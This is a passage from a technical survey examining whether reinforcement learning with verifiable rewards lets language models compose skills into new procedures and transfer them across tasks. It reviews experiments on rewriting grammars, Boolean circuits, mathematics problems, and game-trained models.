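Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. The system has 20 letters, each with one to three replacement strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction turns such a string back into its letter.

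The pretraining text consisted of random chains of valid steps with no goal. Each step applied only one rule, at one place. So the researchers know exactly which steps the model saw before reinforcement learning.

After pretraining, the model had to contract a long word to the single letter from which a program had expanded it. For each step, it wrote the word before the change, the rule and its position, and the word after, with a limit of 256 tokens in total. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. The base model rarely solved the harder problems, even with many attempts. The table shows the percentage of the 16 problems at each level that it solved at least once.

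| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on problems of difficulty 1 to 3, 60% of them difficulty 1. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended in the right letter. The verifier did not check whether the intermediate steps obeyed the rules.

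The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems at difficulties 4 and 5, but the trained model solved problems at those difficulties within 16 attempts. This comes close to discovery at a budget of 1,024, though a strict test would give the trained model only one attempt. The problems are hard only because of the limit on length. With more room, applying one rule at a time would solve them, so the model had to find a shorter procedure.

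### How two steps become one

Suppose the grammar lets *ae* contract to *c*, and *bc* contract to *a*. The plain way to reduce *bae* takes two steps:

1. Contract *ae* to *c*, which turns *bae* into *bc*.
2. Contract *bc* to *a*.

The trained model could write *bae* → *a* as a single step, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. This is valid because the two rules together give the same result, and it saves a line of text. The model also learned parallel contractions, which apply separate rules at the same time. If *dff* contracts to *b* and *ae* to *c*, then *dffae* can become *bc* in one step.

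These shortcuts came late, and early successes mostly applied one rule at a time. Macro contractions began to increase around training step 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions rose later still. By the end, most of the macro contractions in the model's attempts had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing earlier shortcuts on new problems.

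Since the verifier checked only the format and the last letter, the model could also have earned reward by breaking the rules. The researchers checked every step against the grammar and found that GRPO kept invalid contractions rare. Rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of problems improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it produced many more invalid contractions. The model trained this way also found some macros but reused them less.

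GRPO's use of failed attempts may explain the difference. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, suppose that a particular shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the shortcut gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO makes a shortcut more likely only if the shortcut is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose a group has two successes and two failures, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the rewrite minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on the successes, including the one with the invalid rewrite, so it trains the model to copy the mistake.

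This formula leaves out several parts of training, including the cap on each update, so it indicates a direction but not an amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as the policy gradient. The gap between the methods therefore seems to come from repeatedly copying small batches of successes.

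The pretraining text also mattered. The researchers varied how strongly the random chains favored contractions over expansions. When the chains did not favor contractions, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros. Another version of the text contained about as many contractions as one that had worked, but fewer of them were consecutive. The model trained on it did about as badly as the one whose chains did not favor contractions. So besides knowing the individual rules, the model needed to have seen several contractions in a row before it could learn to merge them.

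### Boolean circuits

In the grammar, every macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorized the rewarded ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked this with the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is therefore always false, and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A.

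The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. They then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Every successful solution used at least one valid macro.

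The program that made the circuits chose new variable names each time, so memorized strings would have been useless. In the table, X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Simplification | Needed during GRPO | Circuits on which the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
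| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The supervised examples contained none of these simplifications. The model extended what it had learned to the third, which also removes a part that always has the same value, but it never applied the fourth, which works for a different reason. The new procedures carried over to new circuits and to one closely related simplification, but training on some simplifications did not make the model good at finding every kind.

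### When the parts are there but no whole appears

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. The paper used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the supervised examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning improved the model on chains of three to five. When they included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

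Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that such results disagree because the base models started from different positions. Qu describes three regimes.

| Regime | Primitive skills | Full-solution support | Expected effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | high | high | existing solutions become more reliable |
| Composition-limited | high | low | new compositions, if training samples some successes |
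| Acquisition-limited | low | low | little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

Qu proposes measuring primitive skills by giving the model the correct intermediate result, asking it to perform the next operation, and recording the success rate of its weakest operation. If a model solves whole problems but fails these tests, the tests are probably wrong, or the model has memorized the answers or uses another method.

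Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. A large improvement would suggest that the model has trouble putting a solution together. The same test could show whether a model that fails on PREPEND lacks one of the operations or only the plan.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, so that 7 becomes 0. Applying F and then G turns 47120 into 71204 and then 01204. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and an attempt succeeded only if every intermediate string was right.

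Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training and then trained each with GRPO three times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 150 new problems, before and after GRPO.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
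| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems in 64 attempts each. The two Qwen models still solved none after GRPO. A hundred examples of mixed problems were enough to change this, because they led to some successes that GRPO could reinforce.

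Gemma improved without any mixed examples. Qu found that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. A test on 150 problems could easily miss a rate this low, yet it seems to have been enough to start learning.

The experiment is much stronger evidence that full-solution support matters than that primitive skills do. Models trained on F and then on 300 mixed examples improved under GRPO even though they still failed almost every test of G by itself. They had apparently learned to use G only inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the measure of primitive skills hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't.

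The framework explains why reinforcement learning worked for Yuan and colleagues but produced no gain in *Select and Improve*. Yuan's model could already solve some pairs of functions before reinforcement learning, while the Qwen models in the other paper never solved a mixed problem. The model in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which used chains of four string functions, also benefited from help with its first compositions. With reinforcement learning alone, it stayed below 3%. Supervised training on compositions brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

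### Difficulty and exposure

Developers who want a model to combine its skills in new ways have to choose problems that are new to it but not out of reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for this range of difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models of 100 million weights from scratch on generated arithmetic stories and measured a story's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required. Pretraining covered stories with 2 to 10 operations. A program checked each step of a solution as well as its answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

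On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, whatever problems it trained on. The base model still solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Training on these problems raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when GRPO trained only on problems far beyond the pretraining range.

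In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting. The same calculation can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting with problems of up to 20 operations and the other with only very simple problems. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skill did not transfer to it after reinforcement learning on both settings. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

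None of the simple problems in the second setting had long solutions, so the model had to combine that setting's basic vocabulary with longer calculations it knew from the first. The 1% figure may not hold for larger models or other kinds of problems, because the experiment covered only one of each. But the experiment shows that a small amount of simple material can make a large difference.

### Removing one of the parts

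If composition builds on primitive skills, removing one of those skills should prevent it. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with questions about invented people. Combined questions required the model to recall facts that appeared only in its training data and use them with facts that appeared only in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor and ask for the occupation of her business partner, whom the model had to remember.

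The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B supervised training either on questions that combine recall and reading or on each skill separately. They tested each version on familiar sequences of relations (such as "business partner, then occupation"), new sequences of familiar relations, and sequences with a relation that never appeared in a training question. The table shows the percentage of combined questions answered correctly before any reinforcement learning.

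| Supervised training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Training on combined questions produced high scores on familiar material but low scores on new relations. The researchers then used GRPO to train the models on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned the two skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy in all three tests. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had seen a small number of combined questions started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills but gained almost nothing.

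The same difference appeared when the models were allowed many attempts. The model that had learned both skills separately still did better at 512 attempts than it had before reinforcement learning. The model with supervised training on combined questions lost its advantage over its starting point by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills in the first case and only amplifies old ones in the second.

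That conclusion is slightly overstated. The model with both skills already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions before reinforcement learning, so it could already combine the skills some of the time. The comparison does suggest that a base model's score alone is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Of two models with similar starting scores, the one with separately trained skills improved much more.

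Training a model only on separate skills may not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, yet in almost all cases they failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills improved performance on combined tasks less reliably.

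### Some compositions come later than others

The difficulty of a composition depends on more than the number of parts. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on puzzles with more. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved almost 70% of those with five numbers and around 40% of those with six. These figures exclude failed training runs.

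Success depended heavily on the expression's structure. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle is having to look ahead. Someone who writes 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)) from left to right has to commit to subtracting from 50 before working out what to subtract. The expression (3 + 4) × 6 + 8 also has four numbers and three operations, but it requires less planning because each step can be calculated in the order it is written.

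The difficulty did not appear in a controlled test with supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't inherent to the puzzle. A model trained only on a score may therefore learn compositions it can build step by step well before those it has to plan from the end. For an unfamiliar objective, a long strategy could be easier to learn than a short one that requires more foresight.

### Is composition only sharpening under another name?

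A skeptic could say that nothing new happens in these experiments. If a model sometimes performs each step correctly, it must also sometimes perform the whole sequence correctly. Reinforcement learning then makes each step more reliable, and the apparent new ability is just the resulting increase in the product of the steps' success rates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept the multiplication but draw the opposite conclusion. If each of $M$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole solution succeeds with probability

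$$P=p^M$$

If a problem takes five steps and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, it has a 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%, chance of solving the whole problem. At 70% per step, the chance is about 17%. Wang and colleagues consider a model with the first success rate unable to solve the problem and one with the second usefully able to, so they count the change as a new capability even though training only improved the individual steps.

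The example doesn't quite support this. It assumes that a model with a 0.24% success rate will solve nothing in 128 attempts, but by the usual formula for pass@k it would succeed at least once about 27% of the time. In 1,024 attempts it would succeed about 92% of the time. Improving this model would count as sharpening, because it can already find a solution in an ordinary number of attempts. The argument works better for longer problems, where sharpening each step can amount to discovering the whole solution. A 20-step solution succeeds about once in a million attempts if each step has a 50% chance of success, but 36% of the time if each step has a 95% chance.

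To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The success rate on whole expressions closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). At least in these systems, models that improved at single steps also solved longer expressions more often, and the improvement at single steps was the cause, even though they never trained on longer expressions.

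That can't be the full explanation, because training on single operations would then be enough everywhere. With 90% accuracy on each string function, the formula predicts 81% on pairs and 73% on chains of three, but Yuan and colleagues measured less than 25% on pairs and almost zero on chains of three. Some of this shortfall could come from unusual intermediate strings that make each function harder to apply. But Qu's models performed F and G almost perfectly and still failed all 9,600 attempts at mixed problems, where the formula predicts near-perfect scores.

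The formula leaves out the need to choose the right steps and connect them. A fuller version would be

$$P(\text{solution})=P(\text{right plan})\times\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(\text{step } j\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{right plan and earlier steps})$$

Planning may have been easy for Wang and colleagues' systems, because the expression already lists the elements to combine and the same operation joins them. Qu's models, however, struggled almost entirely with the plan. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats the ways of connecting steps as separate skills. It adds ten ways of passing results between functions, such as sending a third function only the first function's result, or sending it the results of both earlier functions.

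The skeptic can reply that training merely increases the small probability a model already has of choosing the right plan. This is true of Gemma, which succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, and of the string model, which could already solve pairs. It is less convincing for the harder problems in the rewriting grammar, where Abdulsalam and colleagues found no success in 1,024 attempts at each. The model learned shortcuts on shorter problems and then used them on these longer ones. Training may therefore discover larger compositions of skills by first making smaller ones more likely.

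This route depends on having smaller compositions to learn from. A chain of five functions contains pairs, and a long word in the grammar contains short strings that the model can contract. PREPEND seems to have no smaller composition to start from, because putting even one symbol at the front of a tape of unknown length requires the whole procedure.

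## Whether competence trained on one task carries to others

The model that mastered HAS problems in Manufactoria learned to build one type of factory. A developer who wants a different type may have to write new problems and train it again. RLVR could still work as a training method for every objective if each one gets its own training run and weights, but that wouldn't mean a single model could pursue any goal it was given.

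The two claims put "for every goal" (∀g) and "there are weights" (∃θ) in a different order:

$$\text{one model per goal:}\quad \forall g\;\exists\theta:\; J_g(\theta)\ge c_g$$

$$\text{one model for all goals:}\quad \exists\theta\;\forall g:\; J_g(\theta)\ge c_g$$

Here $J_g(\theta)$ is the average score that a model with weights $\theta$ earns on goal $g$, and $c_g$ is the score that counts as competent. An ability is goal-neutral if it can serve any goal. A single model that is competent at every goal would have such an ability in a strong sense, because it would have the ability before anyone chose the goal. If each goal needs its own model, only the training method is goal-neutral, and each model's skill may be useless for any other goal.

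No real model could be competent at every goal, so the practical question is how far a skill extends beyond the objectives that produced it. Researchers study this as transfer, or improvement on tasks the model did not train on.

### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer is easiest when the new task is nearly a copy of the training task. For example, a model in the key-and-hammer world learned to change tools on a rule where it had never tried the alternative. *OMEGA*, the collection of generated mathematics problems, distinguishes three harder kinds of transfer, adapted from Margaret Boden's classification of human creativity.

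| Transfer | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| To harder versions ("exploratory") | Count the rectangles inside an eight-sided figure | Count them inside a twelve-sided figure |
| To new combinations ("compositional") | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| To problems that need a different idea ("transformative") | Count the five-letter words that a small set of letters allows | Count the words of length *n* when three letters are available *n* − 1 times each |

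Working through cases solves the five-letter problem, but there are too many cases when the length is an unspecified *n*. A better method is to count all 3<sup>*n*</sup> strings that can be made from the three letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3. The calculation is simpler than in training, and the difficulty is giving up a method that training has just rewarded.

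Whether an idea counts as different depends on what the model has already learned. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick, so a model's pretraining data may well include it. The test is whether the model uses the trick after training that rewarded something else.

### Programs for bouncing balls

Sun and colleagues tested all three kinds of transfer by having a model write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Each problem gives the shape of a container and the starting position and speed of an object inside it, and the program must calculate where the object will be at a given time. The verifier compares the program's results with those of Box2D, an established physics simulator. Six families of problems each add one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several objects.

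The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model they had used for HAS, on 1,000 of the easiest problems from each family. The model could already solve some of these, so they rewarded only complete solutions. After a long plateau, the success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained model solved.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
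|---|---|
| Same level as in training | 70–85 |
| One level harder | 50–75 |
| Two levels harder | 15–50 |
| Three levels harder | under 10 |
| Two complications at once, never paired in training | 60–70 |
| Special motions, such as perfectly periodic paths | near 0 |

Before training, the model rarely solved the harder problems and solved almost none of the pairs, so the skill did transfer, but it faded quickly as difficulty rose. Part of that decline probably comes from the problems themselves, because harder levels produce more collisions, and a program with a small error in its collision code may simulate three bounces correctly but not thirty. The score of GPT-5, a leading model when Sun and colleagues ran the tests, also fell from about 80% to about 10% within two levels on problems with several objects.

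The failure on periodic paths, such as an object bouncing straight up and down, is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues think such cases require the model to discover a new regularity in the motion. But the physics is the same, and a fully correct simulator would handle these paths like any other. The programs may have failed because of rounding errors or unusual collisions, in which case the test measures precision more than originality.

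### The same tests in mathematics

*OMEGA* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics problems at a time. Transfer to harder versions varied by subject. On logic puzzles, where the model had to work out an arrangement from clues, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even when training covered all four levels below it.

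The model generally failed to combine skills it had learned separately, but some pairs were exceptions. Training on the two most successful pairs raised scores on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill in a pair with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, and when they replaced both, it often disappeared. Learning to combine skills therefore depended on which skills the model had practiced, and a developer may not know which ones to choose for an unfamiliar objective.

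On problems that needed a different idea, accuracy after training remained low and was often zero. One test used the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that do not depend on one another. Training raised accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 percentage points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on unusual ones. Practice with one method seems to have displaced a better method the model already had. Accuracy on problems that needed a different idea rose notably in only one setting, where the model still used the familiar method and succeeded on variants simple enough for that method to work.

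The bouncing-ball model combined skills far more successfully. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because programs often combine structurally, meaning that separate pieces of code can work side by side. For example, a simulation can update an object's speed for gravity and then move the walls, without changing the code for either. Many mathematical problems instead require strategic combination, in which the solver has to think of a new step that isn't part of either skill.

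One of *OMEGA*'s examples shows the difference. It asks for the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor as

$$(x^2+1)(x^3-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

so the answer is $x^2+1$. Someone who has practiced only divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials still has to see that polynomials have factors to compare, as whole numbers do. *OMEGA* deliberately chose combinations that a model couldn't solve by applying one skill and then the other.

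The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The bouncing-ball study used a newer model and six times as many training problems, and trained it on all six skills in the same run. A fair test would compare both kinds of combination using the same model and the same amount of training.

### From arcade games to mathematics

All of these tests stay within one subject, but a goal-neutral ability would have to carry over to tasks that look nothing like the training. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two simple visual games and then tested it on mathematics.

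The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 grid, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves from a given position. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. They generated 36,000 training examples for each game, none of which contained equations or worked mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

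| Test | Base model | Trained on Snake | Trained on Rotation | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Counting and arithmetic in scenes of objects | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Scores on scenes of objects improved most, but this gain isn't specific to games, since four other models trained from the same base on mathematics or visual reasoning scored between 76% and 83% on the same test. Training on two games together added only two or three points on university subjects and general mathematics.

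On one mathematics test, the model trained on Snake did better on questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and the model trained on Rotation did better on questions about angles and lengths. Snake takes place on a grid and Rotation is about angles, so the models may have learned particular skills that mathematics also uses. That would be real transfer, but it would help with a new objective only if the objective needed those skills.

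Xie and colleagues also tested the model on seven Atari video games without further training. Its combined score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders account for about 90% of the increase, because the combined score is a sum of raw points and some games award far more than others. Scores rose slightly or moderately in three other games, stayed the same in Pong, and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

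Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, compared training on mathematics with training on three text games: matrix games, tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy. In matrix games, the model chooses an action from a grid of payoffs that also depend on an opponent's choice. In Who's the Spy, players describe a secret word and then vote on who has a different one. The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its last column averages four tests of general knowledge, social reasoning and sentence writing.

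| Trained on | Mathematics | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Spy | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.6 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 53.4 |
| Mathematics | 58.4 | 39 | 31 | 18 | 52.5 |
| Matrix games | 58.2 | 64 | 23 | 27 | 55.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 49.8 | 57 | 78 | 33 | 56.3 |
| Who's the Spy | 55.6 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 54.0 |
| All four, taking turns | 57.8 | 49 | 36 | 42 | 57.4 |

The paper gives 42.0 as the general score of the model trained on mathematics, but the four results it is based on average 52.5, which is the figure in the table. Adding games to the mathematics training therefore raises the score by about 5 points, not the 15 that the paper reports.

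Training on tic-tac-toe raised the score on matrix games by 17 points, but training on matrix games lowered the score on tic-tac-toe by 17. Both games reward anticipating an opponent, so a general strategic skill learned in one should have helped in the other. The tic-tac-toe and Spy scores come from 100 rounds each, so a difference of ten points between two models could easily be chance.

The general score also depended on how the developers mixed the tasks. When every update combined attempts from all four tasks, the score was 53.0%, slightly below the base model's. It reached 57.4% only when each update used a single task and the developers alternated between tasks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the tasks interfere with one another in mixed updates.

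### Learning the rules of a new game

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can take up a new objective. Its agent, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at first knows only which actions it can take in a game. It writes a rulebook and a list of strategic advice from the record of its play, and consults both in later games. It revises the rulebook every five games. GRPO trains the weights at the same time, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

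After training on Minesweeper, the agent won 53.5% of its games on the training layouts and 50.4% on new ones. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, the corresponding rates were 97.3% and 93.8%. The agent had therefore done more than memorize positions from the training layouts.

The researchers then froze the weights of the model trained on Frozen Lake and had it play Minesweeper, writing a new rulebook as it went. It won 46.9% of its games, while the original model, given the correct rules in its prompt, won 25.8%. Frozen Lake doesn't involve deduction from numbers, as Minesweeper does, so the model seems to have become better at learning games in general.

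However, the original model in this comparison did not write notes from its earlier games. The notes matter, since an agent trained on Minesweeper without a rulebook barely improved, and one that wrote its rulebook only once soon stopped improving. Letting the original model keep the same kind of notes would show how much the training on Frozen Lake contributed. The model may also have recognized Minesweeper without being told the rules, since it is an old and widely discussed game.

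### Training on hundreds of environments

One or two games may be too narrow to teach a general skill. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more attempts in one world from creating worlds with new rules, which can differ in the available actions, their effects, the information the agent receives, and the feedback. More attempts in one world can make a model reliable there, but they give it no practice at adjusting to different rules.

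*RLVE* (2025) introduced 400 environments, programs that generate problems and check the answers. Each one adjusts its difficulty to the model during training, so that fewer groups of attempts all succeed or all fail. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-weight model already trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. Adding environments also consistently improved performance.

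Building environments by hand takes work, so researchers have looked for easier ways to get variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines existing environments into larger problems in four ways. Training on combinations of 50 environments gave results comparable to training on 300 separate ones. *SCALER*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, converts programming problems into environments that can produce unlimited new examples. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 environments for reasoning about pictures.

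These results support training on varied rules, but reasoning benchmarks usually cover subjects that people have written about extensively, such as mathematics and programming. A model that improves on these benchmarks after solving artificial puzzles has transferred a skill from unfamiliar tasks to familiar ones. To become competent at an unprecedented objective, it would have to transfer skills to an unfamiliar task, where pretraining helps much less.

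### Reasoning habits, formatting and thinking time

One explanation for positive transfer is that RLVR teaches general habits, such as trying alternatives, checking results and planning ahead, which would be useful for almost any goal. Another is that training makes the model write answers in the expected form and use more tokens to reason before answering. This can raise scores on many tests without giving the model any new ability.

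As with ProRL's base model, answers that the verifier cannot read lower the score:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{readable})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{readable})$$

If 60% of a model's answers are readable and 75% of those are correct, its score is 45%. Making every answer readable would raise the score to 75%, assuming the same share of the unreadable answers were correct.

The smaller model in *GIFT*, with 1.5 billion weights, initially scored 27.6% on questions about social situations, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers. Training on mathematics, matrix games, tic-tac-toe or Who's the Spy raised the score to between 60.7% and 65.9%. Four such different tasks are unlikely to have taught the same amount of social reasoning. More likely, each taught the model to answer properly. The larger model started at 75.4% and barely changed.

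Formatting may also distort comparisons with other trained models. In *Play to Generalize*, the game-trained model scored almost 29 points higher on geometry than MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics from the same base model. But MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one of the two sets of geometry problems and 3.8% on the other, where the base model scored 45.6%. A drop that large suggests a problem with how MM-Eureka gave its answers.

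Several controls can help to separate the explanations.

| Control | What it tests | Use in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Require the same simple answer format from every model | Whether formatting explains the gain | Xie and colleagues, for Atari |
| Reward random answers on the same task | Whether practice with the task and format is enough | Xie and colleagues |
| Continue the earlier training instead | Whether any extra training would help | *RLVE* |
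| Give the original model the same notes | Whether the notes explain the gain | Wang, Wu and Xu gave it only the rules |
| Allow both models the same number of thinking tokens | Whether longer thinking explains the gain | Not among the main comparisons in the game studies |

When Xie and colleagues trained a model on Snake with random moves as the correct answers, its average on mathematics, geometry and scenes of objects was 49.4%, almost the same as the base model's 49.1%. With the real answers, the average was 62.3%. So seeing the game and practicing its answer format were not enough to produce the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on the same game data also did not help overall, and it lowered the mathematics score by 9.7 points and the geometry score by 12.7.

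The random-answer test does not rule out longer thinking as the cause of the gain. When the moves marked correct are random, thinking longer earns no extra reward, so training does not encourage it. With the real answers, longer thinking can lead to better moves and so earn more reward. The model's responses did grow longer, and the design choices that raised its scores, such as asking for the worst move as well as the best, also made its responses longer. Xie and colleagues take the extra length as a sign of better reasoning, but it could also account for the whole gain if the base model would do as well with the same amount of thinking.

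The comparison in *RLVE* is stronger evidence against formatting as the explanation, because its starting model had already learned to reason at length and to give answers that a program could check. Training in varied environments raised its score by about 3 points, while more training of the original kind hardly helped. That gain is small, but it is harder to attribute to formatting than a 30-point gain in a model that had been answering in the wrong format.

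Thinking longer also overlaps with good habits such as checking an answer, because checking takes tokens. Learning to think longer about every problem would be useful for many goals, but a developer might get the same benefit by changing a setting. If the trained model still did better with the same token budget, it would have learned to use tokens better. Even that advantage would count as goal-neutral in the strong sense only if it held for objectives that require unfamiliar strategies. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to testing this, unless its training included similar games.

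## How much of the competence comes from pretraining

A model that gets better at geometry by playing Snake must have known some geometry beforehand, because the game contains no equations or worked problems. Other gains from RLVR may also depend largely on what the model learned from human text. If so, RLVR would be seriously limited on unprecedented objectives, where human text helps least.

Researchers hold three positions on this, which differ over what the base model can already do.

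- Storage: pretraining stores the competence and reinforcement learning selects it. The base model already carries out the whole procedure now and then, and training makes it do so more often.
- Assembly: pretraining supplies the parts and reinforcement learning assembles them. The base model can carry out each operation by itself but almost never the whole procedure.
- Creation: optimization creates the competence. After training, the model carries out at least one necessary operation that it could not carry out before.

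| Position | Effect of what the base model knows | Effect of a random reward | Training on an unprecedented objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | decides almost everything | may help, if it makes the model settle on a method it already has | brings little improvement |
| Assembly | a missing part blocks progress, and supplying it removes the block | should not help | works if the parts are familiar |
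| Creation | changes how long training takes, but not where it can end | should not help | works, given enough attempts |

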